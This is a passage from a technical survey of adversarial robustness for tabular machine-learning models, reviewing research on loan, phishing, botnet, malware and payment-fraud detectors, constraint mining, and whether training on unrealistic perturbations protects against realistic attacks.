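A weakness of these rankings is that they count only one class. A bank that refuses every application catches every bad loan, with or without an attack. Simonetto and colleagues also publish overall accuracy and precision, from which one can work out how many good loans each model refuses:

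| Model for the loan data | Bad loans caught | Caught under attack | Good loans refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| STG, ordinary | 66.4% | 53.6% | 36% |
| TabTransformer, ordinary | 69.5% | 7.9% | 38% |
| TabTransformer, adversarial training | 73.9% | 70.3% | 45% |
| TabTransformer, adversarial training with CTGAN rows | 79.5% | 78.5% | 54% |
| STG, adversarial training with CTGAN rows | 82.0% | 81.2% | 58% |
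| TabNet, adversarial training with rows from the generator GOGGLE | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Simonetto and colleagues exclude completely collapsed models, like the last one, from their main comparison. But part of the two CTGAN models' high scores also comes from refusing more applicants. Adversarial training alone is more convincing for TabTransformer, since it raised the share of bad loans caught under attack by 62 percentage points and the share of good loans refused by 7.

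### Mining the rules from the data

Writing rules by hand requires someone who knows the data. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) learns them from the training rows instead. The rules are denial constraints, which come from database research and list conditions that no pair of rows may meet at the same time. For the loan data, one rule might be that if two applicants have the same income, the one with more debt can't have a lower ratio of debt to income. To check an altered row, CaFA compares it with a real training row. A constraint may fail for up to 1% of the training data, so one mistyped entry doesn't eliminate a useful rule.

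The researchers measured how many genuine rows obey all the rules and how many deliberately corrupted rows break at least one. For a dataset of bank customers, the results were:

| Rules | Genuine rows accepted | Corrupted rows rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 51,000 from an older mining method | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| 100 denial constraints | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| 5,000 denial constraints | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| 7,000 denial constraints, each checked against 500 training rows | 14.4% | 100% |

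They chose the set of 5,000 as the best balance, although it treats more than a tenth of real customers as impossible. Even the hand-written rules used to corrupt the rows include patterns in the data as well as logical necessities. One requires every student to be single and at most 35 years old. A married 40-year-old student would be unusual in this dataset, but a bank could have one as a customer.

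### Small changes to few columns

CaFA scales numeric columns by their range and limits changes to them with an l-infinity budget of 1/30. With the loan ranges from earlier, income can change by up to about 6,700, and age, which ranges from 20 to 80, by up to two years. A whole-number column that spans fewer than 30 units can't change.

Changes to categorical columns don't count toward this norm, so the attacker can switch "employed" to "self-employed" even with a small budget. CaFA discourages these switches by trying to keep the number of changed columns, L0, small, but it doesn't cap that number.

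The attack then has three parts:

1. TabPGD, a version of PGD for tables, scales each step to the column's range and rounds whole numbers. For categories, it adds up the gradients over many steps and picks the category with the largest sum.
2. A second procedure runs TabPGD repeatedly. After each run it freezes the column that contributed least, until the attack no longer works with the columns that remain.
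3. Z3, a program that solves systems of logical rules, looks for a valid row close to the result. It may change only some of the columns, and CaFA searches for the smallest number that is enough.

The second procedure, adapted from Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, cut the number of changed columns by up to half. Successful attacks changed 15% to 30% of all columns on average. The solver doesn't use the model's predictions, so it can undo the attack while fixing a rule violation. This is a good reason to let it change as little as possible.

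CaFA produced more rows that were both valid and misclassified than the earlier attacks on all three datasets tested. Its success rate depended heavily on the rules. On the bank data, it was about 78% with a weak set and about 30% with a set close to the chosen quality. Sheatsley and colleagues had earlier reached 60% on phishing data with the older kind of rule and concluded that rules make models considerably harder to attack. CaFA reached 87.6% with that kind of rule. Loose rules seem to offer little protection, while strict ones reduce the success rate, partly by excluding rows that could exist.

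### Eleven real phishing pages

A valid row is useful to an attacker only if someone can build the website it describes. Ben-Tov and colleagues tried this by hand with 11 phishing pages from the public archive PhishTank, and up to about 55% of them evaded their detector. In one case, they made the address one character longer, removed a digit from it and added an email command to a part of the page's code that never runs. The page looked the same and still worked.

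The mined rules didn't help here, as keeping the number of changed columns small worked just as well without them. The rules caught crude errors, such as an address with more digits than characters, but missed finer relations between the shares of different kinds of link. This may be partly because the researchers, to save time, allowed only comparisons of a column with the same column in another row. Such comparisons can't directly express that two shares add up to at most 100%, or that total debt equals card debt plus the car loan.

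Mining also becomes slow with many columns. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) considered CaFA but found that its mining tool couldn't handle the datasets they wanted to use.

### Models that read labelled rows when they predict

Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL are pretrained, largely on synthetic tables. They predict the outcome of a new loan from a set of labelled loans, called the context, without further training. Djilani and colleagues attacked two of them with CAA, again with a budget of 0.5. The attacker could see the model and its context but change only the new row.

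Under attack on the loan data, the second version of TabPFN caught 8.5% of bad loans and TabICL caught 10.2%, compared with 52.6% for STG. Broad pretraining therefore gave no protection in this test. The researchers then gradually replaced rows in the context with attacked versions, without changing the model's weights. This raised the share of bad loans caught under attack from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%. An adversarially trained STG reached 81.5%, almost the same as TabularBench's STG model with CTGAN rows, a model that rejects more than half of the good loans.

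In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) return to an l-infinity ball without rules between columns. They divide each feature of two network-traffic datasets by its standard deviation and test budgets from 0.05 to 0.50. Because the attack can change every feature, they claim only that the models have weaknesses, not that an attacker could send the altered traffic.

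They also compare the attack with random noise of the same l-infinity size, which is a useful check when the budget is large. On one dataset, at a budget of 0.05, the attack changed TabICL's prediction for 35 percentage points more rows than noise did. At 0.50, the difference was less than one point, because noise changed predictions almost as often. On the other dataset, the difference grew from almost zero to 51 points over the same range. XGBoost, a conventional model, was vulnerable too: the attack changed its prediction for up to 52 points more rows than noise did.

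Attackers can also alter the context rows, a change that no distance on the submitted row can measure. Nassiri and colleagues altered 10 of 2,000 context rows so that the model would classify a malicious row as harmless if it carried a certain marker. On one of the datasets, this worked on 96% of marked rows for TabPFN-2.5 and more than 99% for TabICL.

A change to the context can also preserve useful information and still be very large under every norm. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) replaced the values in each column with their ranks. Take incomes of 20,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 1,020,000. Scaled from 0 to 1, the incomes are 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 1, and their ranks are 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. The third income moves by 65% of the range, although the order is the same. Averaged over 24 datasets, the ranking lowered TabPFN's accuracy by 8.0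 points and TabICL's by 10.1. Mitra, which first converts its inputs to quantiles, lost only 0.4 points.

### What the norm still does

Without a norm, the rules would let an attacker submit any valid row that leaves the fixed columns unchanged. For example, a loan applicant could copy most of a wealthy customer's form. The norm excludes this, but the usual budgets have little to do with how much an applicant could change without being caught.

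Simonetto and colleagues chose L2 because it is well established and, in their view, suits both numbers and categories. They note that nobody had compared the proposed alternatives with each other or with human judgment. They use a distance budget of 0.5 for all datasets as a common setting, not as an estimate of what attackers can do. L2 hardly suits both kinds of column at this budget. With the loan columns scaled by their range, an applicant can add 100,000 to their income but can't switch from "employed" to "self-employed", because that switch is a distance of 1.41.

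The same budget also allows different amounts of change on different datasets. If an attacker spreads the change evenly, a budget of 0.5 lets each of the 63 phishing features move by 6% of its range, but each of the 432 changeable botnet features by only 2.4%. On the botnet data, the size of the budget hardly mattered, while running MOEVA for longer mattered much more. Twice as many generations brought two of the networks below 40%, and ten times as many brought them to zero. On the phishing data, by contrast, raising the budget from 0.5 to 5 brought one adversarially trained TabNet to zero.

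Relations between columns also distort the norm. If the applicant in the first example hides the card debt of 4,000, that column moves by 0.1 of its range. Total debt and the share of income then change automatically, which raises the L2 size from 0.10 to 0.14. If the bank added more columns calculated from the same debt, the L2 size would grow further, although the lie would take no more effort. Measuring the distance only over the columns that applicants fill in themselves would avoid this.

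The norm was most useful in the phishing experiment, where limiting each numeric change meant that small edits to the address were enough. A completely different address might have required buying a new domain. Changing few columns meant fewer kinds of edit and fewer chances to break a rule. Ben-Tov and colleagues use the norm and the number of changed columns as stand-ins for effort because they can compute both for any table without working out what an attack would require. But under their limit of 1/30, a 3% change in the length of an address counts the same as a 3% change in any other numeric column, even if one takes a few keystrokes and the other requires rebuilding the page.

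## Botnets and malware, a test of training on unrealistic perturbations

A distance that misstates an attacker's effort can still be useful for training. If a model learns to resist every small change to a row, including impossible ones, it may also resist the changes that attackers can make. Training this way would save a lot of time. In one set of experiments on Windows malware, PGD altered a row of features in 0.002 seconds, while an attack that produced working malware needed 45 seconds. For 1,500 files, that is three seconds compared with almost 19 hours.

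### From the row back to the program

A malware detector works on a row of features that software extracts from a program, such as which permissions the program requests. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the set of possible rows the feature space and the set of real objects behind them the problem space. For images the two are nearly the same, since an attacker can set any pixel to any value. For software, many programs produce the same row, some rows match no program, and an attacker has no gradient to follow when editing the code.

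Pierazzi and colleagues list four things that a problem-space attack has to specify:

- Available transformations are the edits the attacker can make. Someone may be able to add code to an app but not remove any without breaking it.
- Preserved semantics means that the altered object still does its job. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the attacker has to rely on tests or on edits that are safe by design.
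- Plausibility means that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
- Robustness to preprocessing means that the changes survive automatic clean-up, such as the removal of code that never runs.

To meet these conditions, the attacker usually has to change more features than intended. For example, adding one function call to an app may also require adding the values it takes and the libraries it uses. If the original row is x and the intended change is δ, the new row is x + δ + η, where η stands for these side effects. The same piece of code can have different side effects in different apps. If one insertion switches on 30 yes-or-no features, the total change has an L0 size of 30 and an L2 size of about 5.5, although the attacker made a single edit.

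Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that an attack on the real object can succeed only if some allowed change to the row fools the model. This is the best argument for training on rows, because a model that makes no mistakes on a set of rows can't be fooled by any edit to the real object that produces a row in that set. But the set must include the side effects of those edits, and a small norm ball may not include them.

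They tested their framework on Android malware. Their attack copies code from harmless apps into a malicious one and places it behind a condition that is never true, so the added code never runs. The condition is written so that automatic tools can't easily detect that the code is unused and delete it. They attacked DREBIN, a linear classifier, and Sec-SVM, a version whose weights are more even, as in the early spam filters. The attack evaded both classifiers with every app that the code-copying software could process without an error, usually in under two minutes per app.

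Fooling Sec-SVM took more changed features than fooling DREBIN, but the apps that fooled each were similar in general statistics about their code. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that measuring effort with a norm overestimates the protection Sec-SVM gives. An earlier attack by other researchers stopped at 20 changed features, but evading Sec-SVM takes more than 50 on average, so a test with that limit would probably have made Sec-SVM look safe.

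### Cheap training, realistic tests

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether training on unrealistic changes helps, which Pierazzi and colleagues didn't do. Their paper, *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, covers three domains. In each, they trained one model on examples from an unrealistic attack that takes little compute and another on the same number of examples from a realistic attack. They then ran a realistic attack on both models and on a third with ordinary training.

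The table shows robust accuracy under the realistic attack. For botnets and malware, it covers only malicious examples.

| Data | Ordinary training | Unrealistic attack in training | Realistic attack in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| News topics | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |
| Neris botnet | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot botnet | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
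| Virut botnet | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

For text, the unrealistic attack misspells words, turning "poorly" into "pKorly", and the realistic one replaces words with synonyms. A proofreading service caught 87% of the successful misspellings but only 7% of the successful synonyms. The table's text results come from a second synonym attack that neither model had trained on. Against that attack, training on misspellings gave 36% to 56% of the improvement that training on synonyms gave. Against the synonym attack used in training, it gave only 12% to 31%, but there the other model had the advantage of having trained on that attack. Training on misspellings for four times as long still gave less improvement than training on synonyms.

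The botnet detectors read statistics about network traffic. The unrealistic attack was PGD with an L2 budget of 12 on standardised features, and none of the examples it produced obeyed the rules that relate one feature to another. The realistic attack, FENCE, changes related features together so that, for example, the number of bytes still matches the number of packets. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that training on examples from either attack stopped FENCE completely, although their discussion gives the figure once as 99.7% instead of 100%.

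PGD training also hurt performance on unaltered traffic less than FENCE training did. On Virut, the ROC AUC fell from 80.0% to 78.8% with PGD and to 71.9% with FENCE. However, ROC AUC measures only how well a detector ranks traffic, and the reported robust accuracy leaves out legitimate traffic. A detector that had started to flag more traffic, both legitimate and malicious, could do well on both measures.

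For malware, the realistic attack, AIMED, edits Windows program files and runs them in an isolated environment to check that they still work. PGD training raised accuracy against AIMED by only 0.6 percentage points. Training on examples from MOEVA, the genetic attack used earlier on loan and phishing data, lowered it by half a point, even though all the examples satisfied the rules between columns. Without those rules, the drop was 0.9 points. Raising the number of unrealistic training examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no visible difference. Training on files generated by AIMED raised accuracy against the attack by 19 points and slightly improved accuracy on unaltered files.

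### Direction, distance and the same features

To explain why the domains differ, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the changes the attacks make. They measured whether two attacks move an example in the same direction, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. They also measured how far each attack moves the example, as a fraction of the distance to the nearest real example of the target class that the model classifies correctly.

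| Data | Cosine similarity | Relative distance, unrealistic attack | Relative distance, realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Neris botnet | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Rbot botnet | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Virut botnet | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| Windows malware, PGD | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

On the Neris data, PGD and FENCE also made their largest changes to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443, which botnets often use. On the malware data, PGD changed nearly every feature and MOEVA changed only the ones that describe byte frequencies. AIMED changed byte frequencies and many features that record which system functions a program imports.

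Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that unrealistic examples help if they lie in the same direction as realistic ones, at a similar distance, and involve the same features. This fits the malware result, but it doesn't explain why text got less protection than botnets. The two text attacks match each other at least as well as PGD and FENCE do on Neris, and better on distance. The researchers instead point to how widely the text examples are spread. On positive film reviews, the synonym attack's examples were 72% more spread out than the misspellings, so training on misspellings left some regions uncovered.

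The limits on the attacks may explain the botnet result more simply. FENCE keeps its changes within a maximum distance, and in training it had the same L2 budget as PGD. If the budget was also 12 in the test, every row that FENCE could produce lay inside the ball that PGD had searched during training. In that case, the perfect score shows that training with a norm ball can protect against realistic attacks that stay inside it, but it is little evidence of protection against an attacker who can go further. FENCE also relies on gradients, and the tests on loan and phishing data included a botnet dataset on which a gradient attack failed but genetic search succeeded.

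AIMED had no comparable limit, and on average it moved files roughly 2,000 times as far as PGD did. The paper lists a standard deviation of 629 for MOEVA and 0 for AIMED, but the two values look swapped. If they are, AIMED's average may depend on a few extreme files. The experiment doesn't show whether training with a much larger ball would have protected the malware detector, or how much accuracy the detector would have lost.

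Training also differed between the two domains. The researchers generated new attacks throughout the botnet networks' training. The malware detector was a random forest, so they ran PGD on a separate neural network and retrained the forest once on the results. This weaker procedure can't be the whole explanation, since it worked well with AIMED's files, but it may have put PGD at a disadvantage.

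### Newer tests on malware and network traffic

The experiment in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) removes that disadvantage. They used a neural network that reads Windows programs as images and trained it against PGD with l-infinity budgets of 2/255 and 8/255. They compared PGD with MalGuise, which reroutes function calls inside a program and adds instructions that do nothing, so the program keeps working.

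PGD fooled the undefended detector every time, and MalGuise fooled it 13% of the time. The best PGD training cut PGD's success rate to about 3%, but PGD training gave no consistent protection against MalGuise. When the researchers set the detectors to flag 1% or 2% of harmless programs, MalGuise fooled nearly all the PGD-trained ones about as often as the undefended one, or more often. Detectors trained on MalGuise files still failed against PGD every time. This second failure matters less in practice, because an attacker can't freely choose every pixel of a program's image and still have a program that runs.

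This agrees with the earlier malware result, although an attack success rate of 13% left little room for improvement. It also weakens the argument that training on unrealistic perturbations saves time. Training on recent malware altered by MalGuise reduced the attack's success rate to about 5% and took 0.76 hours per monthly update, compared with 0.71 to 1.08 hours for PGD training. The 0.76-hour figure depends on running the attack on 30 processes at once and altering only a small set of recent files. When Li and colleagues also altered the older training files, an update took 18.4 hours and the detector missed far more unaltered malware.

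Training on realistic edits can also fall short if the training attack chooses among them poorly or the list of edits goes out of date. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained Android malware detectors against two attacks that could insert the same pieces of harmless code but chose them differently. One was Pierazzi and colleagues' attack, and the other used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from trial and error which piece to insert next. Training on the reinforcement learning attack kept the success rate of both attacks below 17%. A detector trained on Pierazzi and colleagues' attack was more than five times as vulnerable to the reinforcement learning attack. The protection also shrank as the attacker gained pieces of code that the defender hadn't used in training.

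*A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (2025) reports that defences built around a norm failed because small changes to network traffic, such as a few extra packets, can greatly alter its features. This doesn't contradict the FENCE result if FENCE stayed within the training budget and the newer attack did not.

### One payment and many aggregates

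In payment fraud, altering a payment has side effects on the summaries of the customer's recent behaviour. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, which researchers at the fraud-detection company Feedzai first presented at a workshop in August 2023, alters the raw payment and then updates the summaries.

Suppose charges to a card total $1,200 in the past hour, including the current payment of $100. If the fraudster reduces that payment to $50, the hourly total falls to $1,150, and the average and any ratios based on it also change. If the fraudster uses a new card, the count of recent payments resets to 1 and the other summaries no longer reflect the old card's payments. As with the hidden card debt on the loan application, a norm on the final row counts all of these changes.

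Directly altering a summary causes the opposite problem. An attack on the final row can raise the number of payments in the past day from 5 to 12 by changing one value, but a fraudster would have to make or move several other payments to get the same result, and each of those would also change other summaries.

The Feedzai researchers therefore measure cost on the raw payment. They interviewed fraud experts and scaled the costs so that making every possible change at full size costs 100:

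| Change to the raw payment | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network details, such as the internet address | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time, by up to a week | up to 18 |
| Amount, from 2% to five times the original | up to 26 |
| New card with the same general features | 33 |
| New card with different features | 49 |

They call the values well motivated but illustrative. With a budget of 30, the fraudster can't change the card at all. With 65, every kind of change in the table is possible, though not all at full size.

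Sums are easy to update exactly, but moving a payment in time changes which payments fall inside each window. For summaries that cover many payments, such as a large shop's monthly total, the researchers look up the average value at the new time. For summaries of individual cards, they predict the value with trained models and drop any summary the models predict badly.

The detector is a LightGBM model trained on online card payments. The attack tries every change, keeps the one that most lowers the fraud score, and repeats this within the budget. The researchers attack a small share of the fraudulent payments in the training data, update the model on the results, and repeat until its performance stops improving.

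This training lowered the detector's partial ROC AUC by 4% to 7% on test data without attacks. Partial ROC AUC here averages the share of fraud caught over all settings that wrongly flag at most 1% of legitimate payments. The ordinary detector scored 0.42, where 1 is perfect. If the percentages are relative, as they are for the validation data, the trained detectors scored about 0.39 to 0.40. But the training prevented a drop of about 30% under moderate attacks. Under the strongest attacks, the ordinary detector did no better than random guessing.

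The value of that trade depends on how often fraudsters attack this way, which the experiment doesn't measure. The researchers also didn't train a detector on a norm ball around the final row, so their results don't show how much protection the simpler method would have given. The results do show that realistic training can be practical for a table with about 250 computed features, at least when its owner has the raw payments and knows how each feature is computed.

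### How often researchers check for realism

Many researchers don't have that information, and few check every aspect of realism. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, reviewed 53 papers that introduced attacks on tabular models. All 53 measured how often the attacks succeed. The review counts how many also took other requirements into account in their design or tests:

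| Requirement | Papers out of 53 |
|---|---|
| Any kind of feasibility | 44 |
| Valid types, ranges and categories | 38 |
| Features that the attacker can't change | 33 |
| Relations between features | 28 |
| All three kinds of feasibility rule | 13 |
| Plausibility | 11 |
| Preserved meaning, so that the true label stays the same | 6 |

The figure of 44 overstates how many attacks produce valid rows, because even a paper that only keeps ages within a valid range counts as addressing feasibility. Of the 28 papers that consider relations between features, 19 enforce them explicitly. Some of the others rely on a generative model to learn the relations from data, and the review cites a study in which up to 99% of the rows from such models broke the rules.

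The plausibility count is also generous, because it includes two papers that only round to whole numbers and keep values in range, and one that uses a norm as a stand-in for what people notice. The low count for meaning is harder to interpret, since some researchers, such as Kireev and colleagues, choose not to require it.

In 34 of the papers, the attack's objective includes a norm. Another 12 report norms when evaluating their altered rows, but don't explain how the values relate to plausibility. The review suggests that norms remain common because they fit existing attack methods and because researchers have no standard alternative.

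Papers in 2026 still used perturbations that may be unrealistic. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) applies l-infinity attacks to phishing and network data without enforcing relationships between columns. It argues that this is reasonable for phishing, where the attacker controls most features of the address, but acknowledges that the altered network rows may be impossible. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) enforces eight equations between network features but still can't guarantee that real packets could produce the altered rows. It also lets the attacker change some features, such as bytes per second, that depend partly on how the victim's computer responds.
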